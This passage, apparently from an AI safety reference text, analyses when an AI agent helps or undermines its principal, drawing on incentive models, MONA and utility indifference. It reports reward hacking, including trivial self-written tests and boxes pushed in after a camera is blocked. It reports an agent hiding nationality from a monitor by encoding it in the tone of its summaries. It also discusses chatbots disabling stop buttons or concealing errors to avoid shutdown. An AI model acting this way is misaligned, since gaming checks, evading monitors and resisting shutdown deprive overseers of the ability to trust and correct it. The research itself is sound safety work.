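
Access to a model's internals has not yet made such inferences easier. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing their prompts. They then had AI agents predict the results of those edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

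## When the agent helps or undermines its principal

In the video service example, only the principal's utility *V* distinguishes better recommendations from autoplay, so a test of whether an agent helps its principal has to include *V*. Sometimes the analyst then needs to know only which way each party wants a variable to move, but more often the analyst also needs the sizes of several effects.

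Let π be the agent's policy and π′ the baseline policy. The principal's gain is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[V]$$

The agent *helps* its principal if *G* is positive and *undermines* it if *G* is negative. Both words refer to results, including side effects, whatever the agent intended.

If the graph has no directed path from the decision to *V*, the decision cannot change *V*, so *G* is zero. If there is a path, the graph does not determine the sign of *G*. *G* is easier to measure than an ICI. It is a difference between two averages, so an experiment that gives some people the agent and others the baseline can estimate it without cross-world assumptions.

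### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to prescribe drugs for a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Doctors usually prescribe a drug with an 80% recovery rate, but the system's objective penalizes cost, so it prescribes a cheaper drug with a 70% recovery rate. If *V* is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 otherwise, the system helps patients relative to no treatment (*G* = 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2) but undermines them relative to usual care (*G* = 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1).

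Either baseline can be reasonable. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, but a possibly negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy. A clinic deciding whether to install the system should compare it with what its patients would otherwise get, which is usual care if the clinic has doctors and no treatment if it has none. The baseline doesn't matter when choosing between two systems, because changing it shifts both gains by the same amount.

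Some earlier measures already include a baseline. MacDermott and colleagues give the option of adding a sign to their goal-directedness score. If the analyst uses *V* as the candidate utility, this sign is the same as the sign of *G* relative to a random policy. Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if it does at least as well as a neutral level of zero.

### One decision and one variable

In the running model, the agent could only act or do nothing. (The results for the extended model and the effort examples below are this reference's own.) Now let *D* be any number, measured from the current level, so that the baseline is *D* = 0 and a negative *D* means doing less than at present. Larger changes cost the agent more, at a rate set by a positive number *k*:

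$$X = aD, \qquad U = bX + cD - \tfrac{1}{2}kD^2, \qquad V = eX$$

Substituting for *X* gives *U* = (*ab* + *c*)*D* − *kD*²/2. A small increase in *D* changes *U* at the rate *ab* + *c* − *kD*, so *U* is highest where this rate is zero:

$$D = \frac{ab + c}{k}, \qquad G = \frac{ea(ab + c)}{k}$$

As before, there is an ICI on *X* exactly when *ab* is not zero.

If *c* = 0, the agent's only reason to change anything is its effect on *X*, and the principal's gain is *a*²*be*/*k*. As long as the agent can influence *X*, *a*² and *k* are both positive, so the agent helps the principal if *b* and *e* have the same sign and undermines the principal if they have opposite signs. To tell which, the analyst only needs to know whether the two prefer *X* to move in the same direction. The analyst needn't know the size of any effect, or even whether *D* raises or lowers *X*, because the agent will choose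 whichever *D* moves *X* the way it prefers.

If *c* is not zero, the gain is *e*(*a*²*b* + *ac*)/*k*. The term *a*²*b* comes from what the agent does for the sake of *X*, and *ac* comes from what it does for other reasons. When these terms have the same sign, signs are still enough to tell whether the gain is positive or negative. When they have opposite signs, it depends on which term is larger in magnitude. For advertisements, let *a* = −1 and *b* = *e* = *k* = 1. If advertisers pay 3 per unit (*c* = 3), the agent runs 2 more units and subscribers lose 2. If they pay 0.5, it runs half a unit fewer and subscribers gain 0.5.

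The agent's effect also depends on its range of options. The agent that declined to hire curators (*a* = *b* = *e* = 1 and *c* = −2) left its subscribers no worse off. If it can also dismiss curators that the service already employs, it chooses *D* = −1 for *k* = 1, and subscribers lose 1.

The cost *k* affects the size of the gain but not its sign. An agent that can make the same changes at half the cost helps or harms its principal twice as much.

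This assumes that the principal doesn't pay the agent's costs. Suppose it does, and *c* is again zero. Subtracting *kD*²/2 from *V* gives

$$G = \frac{a^2 b\,(e - b/2)}{k}$$

Now *b* and *e* must agree in sign and, if both are positive, *e* must also be more than half of *b*. Let *a* = *k* = 1, and suppose the company values each unit of satisfaction at 1 but rewards its agent with 3 per unit. The agent raises satisfaction by 3 and spends 4.5 doing it, so the company loses 1.5 even though both parties want satisfied subscribers.

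### Several efforts at once

Most agents can do more than one thing for a reward. Let the agent make two kinds of effort, $D_1$ and $D_2$, at a cost of half the square of each. One unit of $D_1$ improves recommendations and earns the agent 3. One unit of $D_2$ makes autoplay more insistent and earns it 1. The agent maximises

$$3D_1 + D_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_1^2 + D_2^2)$$

and so chooses efforts of 3 and 1, the same numbers as its reward weights.

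One group of subscribers gains 1 from each unit of better recommendations and loses 2 from each unit of autoplay. With these weights, (1, −2), its total gain is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. A second group dislikes autoplay more and has weights (1, −4), so its total is 3 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −1. The agent helps the first group and undermines the second, even though its behaviour and the sign of every arrow are the same in both cases.

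In general, if *g* lists the agent's reward weights and *p* the principal's, the gain is $G = p_1g_1 + p_2g_2 + \dots$, with one product for each effort. If no product is negative and at least one is positive, the agent helps, whatever the sizes of the weights. If some products are positive and others negative, the signs alone can't determine whether the agent helps, because enlarging one of the principal's weights enough will make *G* positive or negative, depending on which weight is enlarged. Signs are also sufficient less often as the number of efforts grows. If each pair of weights is as likely to agree in sign as to disagree, independently of the others, signs are sufficient in half of all cases with two efforts, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten.

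### The angle between reward and value

If we draw *p* and *g* as arrows from the same point, the sum of products *G* equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them. The agent helps its principal if θ is less than 90° and undermines it if θ is more than 90°. The angle is 82° for the first group of subscribers and 94° for the second.

Economists use this angle to describe how well a measure of an employee's performance matches what the employer wants. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie introduced the model of several efforts with quadratic costs in 1994, and George Baker proposed the cosine as a measure of the match in 2000 and 2002. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in using the angle to measure distortion. They repeat his example of schools that give standardised tests but don't pay teachers by the scores,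 because doing so would lead teachers to teach to the test.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how employees' efforts did serious damage at Sears. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close its repair business across the state.

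For the two-effort model, Gibbons derives the bonus rate that gives employer and employee the largest joint surplus. In the notation used here, it is

$$\frac{|p|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

where |*p*| and |*g*| are the lengths of the arrows. For the first group of subscribers this is 0.1, so the agent should get a tenth of its present reward. Its efforts would then be 0.3 and 0.1, worth 0.1 to the subscribers at a cost of 0.05. At the full reward, the efforts are worth 1 but cost 5. For the second group the best rate is −0.1, which means penalising the agent for the things it now earns money by doing.

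One version of the measure loses the sign because the bonus rate can be negative. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) divides the surplus from the best bonus on a given measure by the surplus from a perfect measure. If the agent doesn't mind risk, this ratio is the square of the cosine, so it is positive for both groups, at 2% for the first and 0.6% for the second. An employer who can turn a bonus into a penalty can make some use of a measure that points the wrong way. Someone who has to keep an agent already trained on that measure can't, and should use the cosine itself.

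A measure's correlation with the principal's objective is a poor substitute for the angle. A company's accounting profit and its share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but paying managers based on profit encourages them to neglect the long term. Gibbons concludes from Baker's work that a good measure is one that induces valuable actions. Similarly, an AI system's reward can encourage actions that don't serve its users, even if the reward has so far risen and fallen with their welfare.

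The angle is also reliable only if all efforts are equally costly. If insistent autoplay costs the agent twice as much as before, $D_2^2$ instead of $D_2^2/2$, the agent makes only half a unit of this effort, and the second group gains 3 − 2 = 1 instead of losing 1. The weights still form an angle of 94°, which wrongly indicates a loss. Dividing each weight by the square root of its effort's cost relative to the first effort's corrects this. The rescaled arrows form an angle of 84°.

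Schnedler's *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (2006) shows that the uncorrected angle can be very misleading when employees dislike risk. Among measures that are equally noisy by a standard definition, the best one may be almost at right angles to the employer's interests. Putting weight on a valuable but very difficult task produces little extra effort, while the employee bears just as much risk.

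When doing one task makes another easier, rescaling isn't enough, so Budde redefines the tasks as combinations of the original ones. In an example with two such tasks, this raises the squared cosine from 1/2 to 3/4. That figure is correct for the redefined tasks, but Budde describes it as the squared cosine between the efforts the employer wants and those the measure induces, which would be 0.9 in this example.

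The reward weights must include everything the agent responds to. Kaarbøe and Olsen find that a distorted bonus can be better than an undistorted one if the employee's career prospects already encourage too much of one kind of effort. The bonus can then offset this, bringing the combined incentive closer to what the employer wants.

### What the objective leaves out

All these calculations assume that the analyst has listed everything the principal values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when the agent's objective omits something. The principal cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The agent's objective increases with some of these attributes and omits the rest. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

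The paper's example is a recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers' utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is harder still. The designers reward the recommender only for revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path from an invented starting point.

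| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Agent's score | Designers' utility | Gain from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | +1.2 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 | +0.7 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | −2.8 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | −4.7 |

The agent at first helps the designers and then undermines them, although its objective never changes and the designers always want more of both things it pursues. An analyst who assigned signs only to the attributes in the objective would find no conflict between the agent and the designers. The damage comes through the two omitted attributes, which fall as the agent diverts resources from them.

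Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the principal's loss eventually exceeds any limit under certain conditions. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. Another is that some omitted attribute can fall very low. Their model also assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. A sum of squares violates this assumption because lowering an attribute below zero increases its square, so the loss in the table stops at 4.7.

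They also show how to choose a better objective when it can include only some attributes. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the utility gained by increasing it, divided by the amount of limited resources the increase uses. If the designers reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the agent doesn't waste resources, a small enough improvement in the agent's score also improves the designers' utility. In the example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity until all four attributes reach 5. After that, the designers should reward diversity and well-being instead. Regular updates like this keep the agent helpful, as long as it changes the world slowly enough for the designers to keep up.

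### Splitting the principal's utility into parts

It is easier to list what a principal values one variable at a time. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule for when this can be done with a causal graph. The value of *x* given *y* is what *x* adds once *y* is settled, *u*(*x*, *y*) − *u*(*y*). Under this rule, once a variable's direct effects are settled, the value it adds no longer depends on any other variable that isn't one of its causes. For example, a risk factor may make an adverse reaction to an antibiotic more likely, but once it is settled whether the patient has the reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of giving the drug.

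Under this rule, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct effects. With ten yes-or-no variables that have at most two direct effects each, an analyst would need to ask about at most 80 values instead of 1,024. If the causal graph changes, the analyst needs to revise only the terms for variables whose direct effects changed.

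The rule applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two variables. Someone who judges the value of orange juice separately from the value of a medicine will misjudge them if the two interact to cause a nasty side effect. The rule may fail in the same way if the graph omits community well-being and two of the recommender's choices affect it.

The rule doesn't determine whether an agent helps its principal. It consists of equations between differences in utility, so if *V* satisfies them, −*V* does too. The analyst still has to find the sign and size of each term, but these questions are smaller and easier to answer separately.

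### Alignment in delegation

A different approach is to compare the two parties' utilities directly, before asking what the agent will do. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, do this for situations in which several people each delegate to their own AI agent. They first put each utility function on a common scale by subtracting a constant and dividing by a measure of its size. Let $u$ and $v$ be the rescaled utilities of an agent and its principal. Their alignment is

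$$\mathrm{IA} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert v - u \rVert$$

where the double bars measure the distance between the two across all possible outcomes. The result is 1 if the parties have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the average utility and use ordinary Euclidean distance. The formula then equals 1 − sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the rescaled utilities. Unlike the squared cosine, it distinguishes an agent that shares its principal's preferences from one that reverses them.

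This angle covers outcomes rather than efforts, including outcomes that the agent would never choose. Sourbut and colleagues intend this, so that alignment doesn't depend on the agent's skill. The drawback is that alignment doesn't determine how much the principal gains. In the original yes-or-no model, the autoplay and curator decisions both have an alignment of 0, because the agent prefers one option and the subscribers prefer the other. But autoplay leaves the subscribers worse off by 1, while not hiring curators leaves them neither better nor worse off.

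Alignment does limit how far the principal can fall short of the best attainable result. For one principal with an optimal agent, their bound reduces to

$$\text{shortfall} \leq 4Km\,(1 - \mathrm{IA})$$

where *m* is the size of the principal's utility before rescaling and *K* is a constant that depends on how we measure distance. The rescaled utilities can differ by at most 2*K*(1 − IA) at any outcome. The agent's choice is the best by its own utility, so the principal can lose at most this much at the outcome the agent chose and as much again at the outcome the principal wanted. For autoplay the bound is 2, twice the actual shortfall.

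A limit on how far an agent's policy falls short of the best policy can show that the agent helps. If the best policy would improve on the baseline by 5 and the shortfall is at most 2, the agent's policy improves on the baseline by at least 3. If the best policy would add only 1, the same limit doesn't show that the agent helps, because its policy could be worse than the baseline by as much as 1.

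With more than one principal, an agent can help its own and undermine another's. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces the value for each by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose each car has exactly the same goals as its passenger. If the cars start on different roads, the passengers get 6 and 2. The car on the beach road can raise its own passenger's utility from 2 to 3 by switching to the motorway, but this cuts the other passenger's from 6 to 3. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both end up there. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and individually optimal agents can leave their principals almost as badly off as possible.

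They also tested how well an observer could estimate these quantities from examples of outcomes and payoffs in randomly generated games. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because measuring capability requires comparing the agents' actions with alternatives that the observer may never see.

### Individuals behind the average

An agent that helps on average may still harm particular people. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky one cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so both have a *G* of 0.3 relative to no treatment. But the risky treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it.

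To capture the difference, they compare what happens to each person with what would have happened to the same person under the baseline. Let $V_\pi$ and $V_{\pi'}$ be one person's utility under the agent's policy and under the baseline. Expected harm counts only the cases where the baseline would have been better, and expected benefit only those where it would have been worse:

$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, V_{\pi'} - V_{\pi})], \qquad \text{benefit} = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, V_{\pi} - V_{\pi'})]$$

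The gain *G* is the benefit minus the harm.

| Treatment | Recovery rate | Benefit | Harm | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| risky | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An agent with the same utility as its patients would be indifferent between these treatments, so even perfect alignment doesn't rule out needless harm. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the agent's objective. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

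Ordinary caution about risk is not a substitute for an aversion to harm. In another example from the same paper, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that dislikes variation in her returns never makes the trade, however weak or strong that dislike is. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats losses that the market would have caused anyway as its own doing. An assistant that dislikes harm never reduces her expected return.

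Richens and colleagues also prove a limit on objectives that depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome, and not on what would otherwise have happened. For any such objective, under mild conditions on the user's utility, the environment can change so that maximising the objective permits a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another would cause less harm and be at least as good for the user on average.

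Philosophers disagree about whether harm should mean leaving someone worse off than they would have been, or being the actual cause of something bad. *Counterfactual harm* takes the first view. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a measure for the second, calculated within the agent's own model of the world. It measures the effect the agent expects its decision to have in cases where the baseline led to an acceptable outcome. For an agent with an accurate model of the two treatments, the expected death rate among patients who would have survived untreated is 20% for the risky treatment and zero for the gentle one.

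Harm is harder to measure than *G*, because no patient is both treated and untreated. A trial of either treatment would show only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated ones recover. Since 20% die after treatment, the treatment can harm at most 20% of patients, and it may harm none. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses similar bounds for systems that narrow the answers an expert may choose from. Such a system can harm a decision only if the expert would have been right without it. Under certain assumptions, observational data are enough to estimate or bound the average harm, and the designer can then adjust the system to keep it below a chosen level.

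### If the analyst already knows the parameters

The calculations of *G* in this section use parameters that the graphical criteria were designed not to need. Carey objects that anyone who knows the parameters can compute the outcome directly and doesn't need an incentive concept. This is largely right for the question of whether the agent helps or undermines its principal, because someone who knows *a*, *b*, *c*, *e* and *k* can calculate *G* and gains nothing from learning that there is an ICI on *X*. If the system is already running and *V* is measurable, an experiment can estimate *G* without these parameters.

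The objection is weaker before the system exists, when a designer may know only the sign of an effect or a range for its size. The incentive analysis then shows which quantities are worth finding out. If the agent's only reason to act is its effect on *X*, the designer needs only the signs of *b* and *e*. If the agent has other reasons that conflict with this one, the designer must also compare *ab* with *c*, but doesn't need to know the size of *e* or *k*.

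For example, the operator of the video service may estimate that each extra unit of advertisements loses the agent between 0.5 and 1.5 in revenue from annoyed subscribers, and that advertisers will pay between 2 and 4. The first unit then brings in at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 more than it loses. From these ranges alone, the operator can conclude that the agent will run more advertisements and so undermine the subscribers, who dislike them.

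Now suppose advertisers will pay only between 1 and 3. The net revenue from the first extra unit could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5. At the low end, the agent cuts advertisements and helps its subscribers. At the high end, it adds more and undermines them. These estimates are therefore too wide to determine whether the agent helps or undermines its subscribers. The operator could find out by showing that annoyed subscribers cost less than 1 per unit, or that advertisers will pay more than 1.5.

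## What is lost when designers remove an incentive

If the operator of the video service can't tell whether its agent will raise or lower satisfaction, it could stop rewarding the agent for changing satisfaction at all. Cutting every path in the graph from the decision through satisfaction to a utility removes the ICI, whatever the parameters. The agent then gains nothing by damaging satisfaction, but it also gains nothing by improving it.

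In the model where the agent can make any amount of effort *D*, the cut means scoring the agent as though *X* had stayed at its baseline of zero. The term *bX* drops out of the agent's utility, which becomes *cD* − *kD*²/2. The agent then chooses *D* = *c*/*k* instead of (*ab* + *c*)/*k*, and the principal's gain changes from

$$\frac{a^2be + ace}{k} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{ace}{k}$$

The table applies this to the video service, with *k* = 1.

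| Decision | *a*, *b*, *c*, *e* | Effort before the cut | Principal's gain before | Effort after the cut | Principal's gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| better recommendations | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| autoplay | 1, 1, 0, −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| advertisements that pay 3 | −1, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 |
| advertisements that pay 0.5 | −1, 1, 0.5, 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| human curators | 1, 1, −2, 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

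Only autoplay gets better for subscribers after the cut. The cut removes the term *a*²*be*/*k*, which is positive when the agent and the principal want *X* to move in the same direction, so the cut benefits the principal exactly when *b* and *e* have opposite signs. In the two advertising rows, the penalty for annoying subscribers had restrained the agent, so it runs more advertisements after the cut. A designer can use the graph to work out how to make the cut, but not whether the cut is an improvement, because all five rows share the same graph.

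### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the cut into a general training method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The method is meant for variables they call *delicate*, such as a person's political beliefs, for which a reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

The designer first chooses a default action $\bar d$, such as showing random posts, and forecasts the value that the delicate variable *Z* would take after it. The agent then scores each possible action *d* by the utility it would bring if *Z* took the forecast value and everything else responded to *d* as usual:

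$$U_{d,\, Z_{\bar d}}$$

Here the agent maximises the same kind of nested counterfactual that the definition of an ICI uses as a test. The forecast of *Z* must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive would return. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making the forecast by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how *Z* tends to change by itself, or freezing *Z* at its present value. The earlier proposal to reward a recommender for clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user takes the last approach.

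The first example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing in the short way. An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective that freezes the person's position would treat the short way as blocked even after barging them, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, this agent updates the frozen position and takes the short way.

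Now suppose the agent can also ask the person to step aside, and that asking always works. An ordinary agent could get 10 by asking or by barging. The path-specific agent does neither, because its objective gives no credit for any change in the person's position. Penalizing the agent for barging would leave it a reason to ask. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a penalty would work in a case this simple, and intend their method for cases where nobody knows how to specify one.

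Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender built by David Krueger and colleagues. Ten types of user choose among ten types of article. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours recommenders that make their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar's team removed this advantage by scoring each recommender as though tastes had followed the forecast.

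Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three kinds of forecast slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of recommendations. Users' loyalty, which was not marked as delicate, changed about as much as before. The extra computation added less than 15% to training time. But tastes still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users come to like what they see.

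The simulation measured drift as distance from users' original tastes. Distance has no direction, so the simulation can't show whether the changes users lost were harmful or welcome. Farquhar and colleagues say they could not score the outcomes for users because, as designers, they don't really know what would be desirable.

### Indifference to a shutdown instruction

Utility indifference, which compensates an agent for being told to shut down, removes an incentive without deleting an arrow from the graph. Suppose a chatbot gets a reward of 10 for running all day and nothing if its user stops it, and the user stops it on 30% of days. Its expected reward is 7, so it would give up as much as 3 to disable the stop button. If the designer gives it 10 whenever the user presses the button, it gets 10 either way and has no reason to disable the button.

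The chatbot also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose the wire from the button has corroded, and inspecting it would reduce the chatbot's earnings from 10 to 9.99. The chatbot doesn't inspect it. Suppose also that users would lose 20 on any day when they press the button and the chatbot keeps running. With the wire broken, they lose an average of 6 a day, so a chatbot that shared their utility would give up the 0.01 to inspect it.

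The same applies to information. If the chatbot discovers that its medical advice has been wrong, telling the user might lead to a shutdown. The compensation removes its reason to hide the mistake but gives it no reason to mention it. If the message takes any effort, the chatbot stays silent. A user who would have pressed the button if fully informed doesn't press it, so the user isn't vigilant in the sense that safe shutdown requires.

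Suppose a chatbot maintains the wire to its stop button because its objective rewards a working button. The chatbot then has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the state of the wire. A designer who rejected every system with an ICI connected with shutdown would reject this chatbot and accept one that has no such incentive and lets the wire corrode.

### MONA

The training method MONA also cuts paths. Its agent gets no credit for later rewards, so it has no ICI on later states, as the theorem in *MONA* shows. In place of those rewards, the agent gets an approval score from an overseer, who judges how useful each action is likely to be later.

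The cut is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent sets up a situation at one step and exploits it at another to earn high reward in a way its designers don't want. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both the same feedback.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google DeepMind, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Feedback on the tests was based on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. On average over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher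 on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

In the second task, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without using nationality and 1 with it. The MONA agent reached roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor rarely detected. Its summaries were more negative for English applicants than for otherwise identical Welsh ones.

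In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and conveyed it by tone. The researchers think the model was already so reluctant to mention nationality that it rarely did so during training. So even the sign of a reward may be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour if the agent never tries what is rewarded.

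The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a small grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera with one box and then push in both. For MONA, the researchers took the approval score from a policy that plays as intended, sometimes with random noise added.

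The MONA experiments also included a version of the game with no approval score, which shows the effect of removing the incentive on later states by itself. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to walk towards a box, so it fails at the task. It needs a longer horizon to push in even one box, and with a long enough horizon it starts to block the camera. The incentive on later states gave the agent a reason both to do the task and to cheat, so in MONA the overseer has to replace the incentive to do the task.

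How much performance MONA gives up therefore depends on the overseer. If the approval score is the future reward that a human expert would earn after each action, a MONA agent provably earns at least as much as the expert. But the agent will miss good plans that the overseer can't recognise. The paper's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. The researchers wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for later systems whose plans people could no longer check.

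The overseer also has to judge plans in advance instead of waiting for results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to sway that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected decisions.

In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval score with a learned one. One classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour, another estimates the probability that it belongs to cheating, and the score is the first probability minus the second. The table gives Heath's best result with this score. The other two rows come from data that the *MONA* researchers released.

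| Training | Games with cheating | Games played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that has barely learned to push boxes has also had little chance to learn to cheat. Longer training might produce more intended behaviour, more cheating or both.

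### Penalties that create an incentive

An impact penalty instead adds a path from the decision through *X* to utility, because the designer subtracts from the agent's utility an amount that grows as *X* moves away from its value under a baseline policy. Carey points out that the agent then has an ICI on *X*, since it gains by keeping *X* near the baseline.

Designers can add an incentive deliberately to reduce harm. The earlier agent that raises *X* only as a side effect (*a* = *c* = *k* = 1, *b* = 0 and *e* = −1) has no ICI on *X* but lowers the principal's utility by 1. Subtracting a penalty of *λX*²/2 from the agent's utility, with *λ* = 1, creates an ICI on *X*. The agent then chooses *D* = 1/2 instead of 1, which halves the principal's loss. A rule against every ICI would forbid this penalty but allow the original agent, which causes the larger loss.

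Adding the same penalty to the general model gives a gain of

$$G = \frac{ea(ab + c)}{k + \lambda a^2}$$

The penalty makes the denominator larger but can't change the sign of *G*. With *λ* = 1, it halves every gain and every loss in the "before" column of the table for the video service. A designer can use it without knowing any signs, but it reduces the benefit from a helpful agent by the same proportion as the harm from a harmful one.

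Penalising only losses avoids this. If the service penalises its agent only for changes that subscribers dislike, the gains of 1 and 0.5 in that column stay the same and the three losses are halved. But the designer then has to know the sign of *e* to tell which changes are losses. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a more general idea of loss. It penalises an agent only for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. This protects options without ranking them, but a change can hurt the principal without closing off any options.

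Carey recommends choosing between a penalty and a path-specific objective based on the designer's concern. A path-specific objective removes a recommender's incentive to manipulate its users and still lets them develop new interests. It doesn't help if the concern is that political content creators will radicalise users, because the recommender isn't the source of that problem. A penalty for departures from a baseline gives the recommender an incentive to suppress those creators' content.

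The baseline then determines which changes the agent resists. If the baseline is the opinions users would have after seeing only inert posts, it already includes any changes caused by their friends, so the agent has no reason to interfere with those changes. If the baseline is users' opinions on the first day, the agent gains by undoing their friends' influence.

### Influence without an incentive

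In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that cutting the causal path that gives an agent an incentive to manipulate someone may not stop the manipulation. Their example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, overrates the weapon and buys it. To remove the incentive, the designer rewards the matching algorithm for the purchases it predicts the player would make if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

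This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, expensive one that is no better. The player learns the same sword skills from an opponent carrying either one. With the player's opinions held fixed, the player would buy the cheaper sword, so the algorithm gains nothing by showing the expensive one.

If the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, a player who loses to it comes to overrate it and also learns how to use one. The algorithm has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but without overrating it, and the data contain no such player because the two changes always occur together. If the algorithm attributes the purchases to opinion, the cut works. If it attributes them to skill, which fits the data equally well, it predicts that the player would buy the mace anyway and goes on matching players with mace-wielders. Data from a few unusual players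 might show which explanation is right, but the algorithm would then treat everyone according to the habits of those players, who may be unrepresentative, such as an artist who buys maces for their looks.

Armstrong and Gorman mention that designers can avoid the problem by holding fixed a random future event instead of a fact about the user. Nothing the agent does now is correlated with such an event, so nothing else can act as a proxy for it. This approach may suit a shutdown signal, but it doesn't help with opinions.

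In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers who had defined control incentives agreed that an agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive. The researchers had just renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" (ICI) to separate it from control as a side effect. The reply was that the danger is greater than "side effect" suggests, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The mace example supports the reply. The graph rules out an ICI on the player's opinion only for an algorithm that maximises the intended quantity, and the algorithm in the example maximises an estimate that it can't check.

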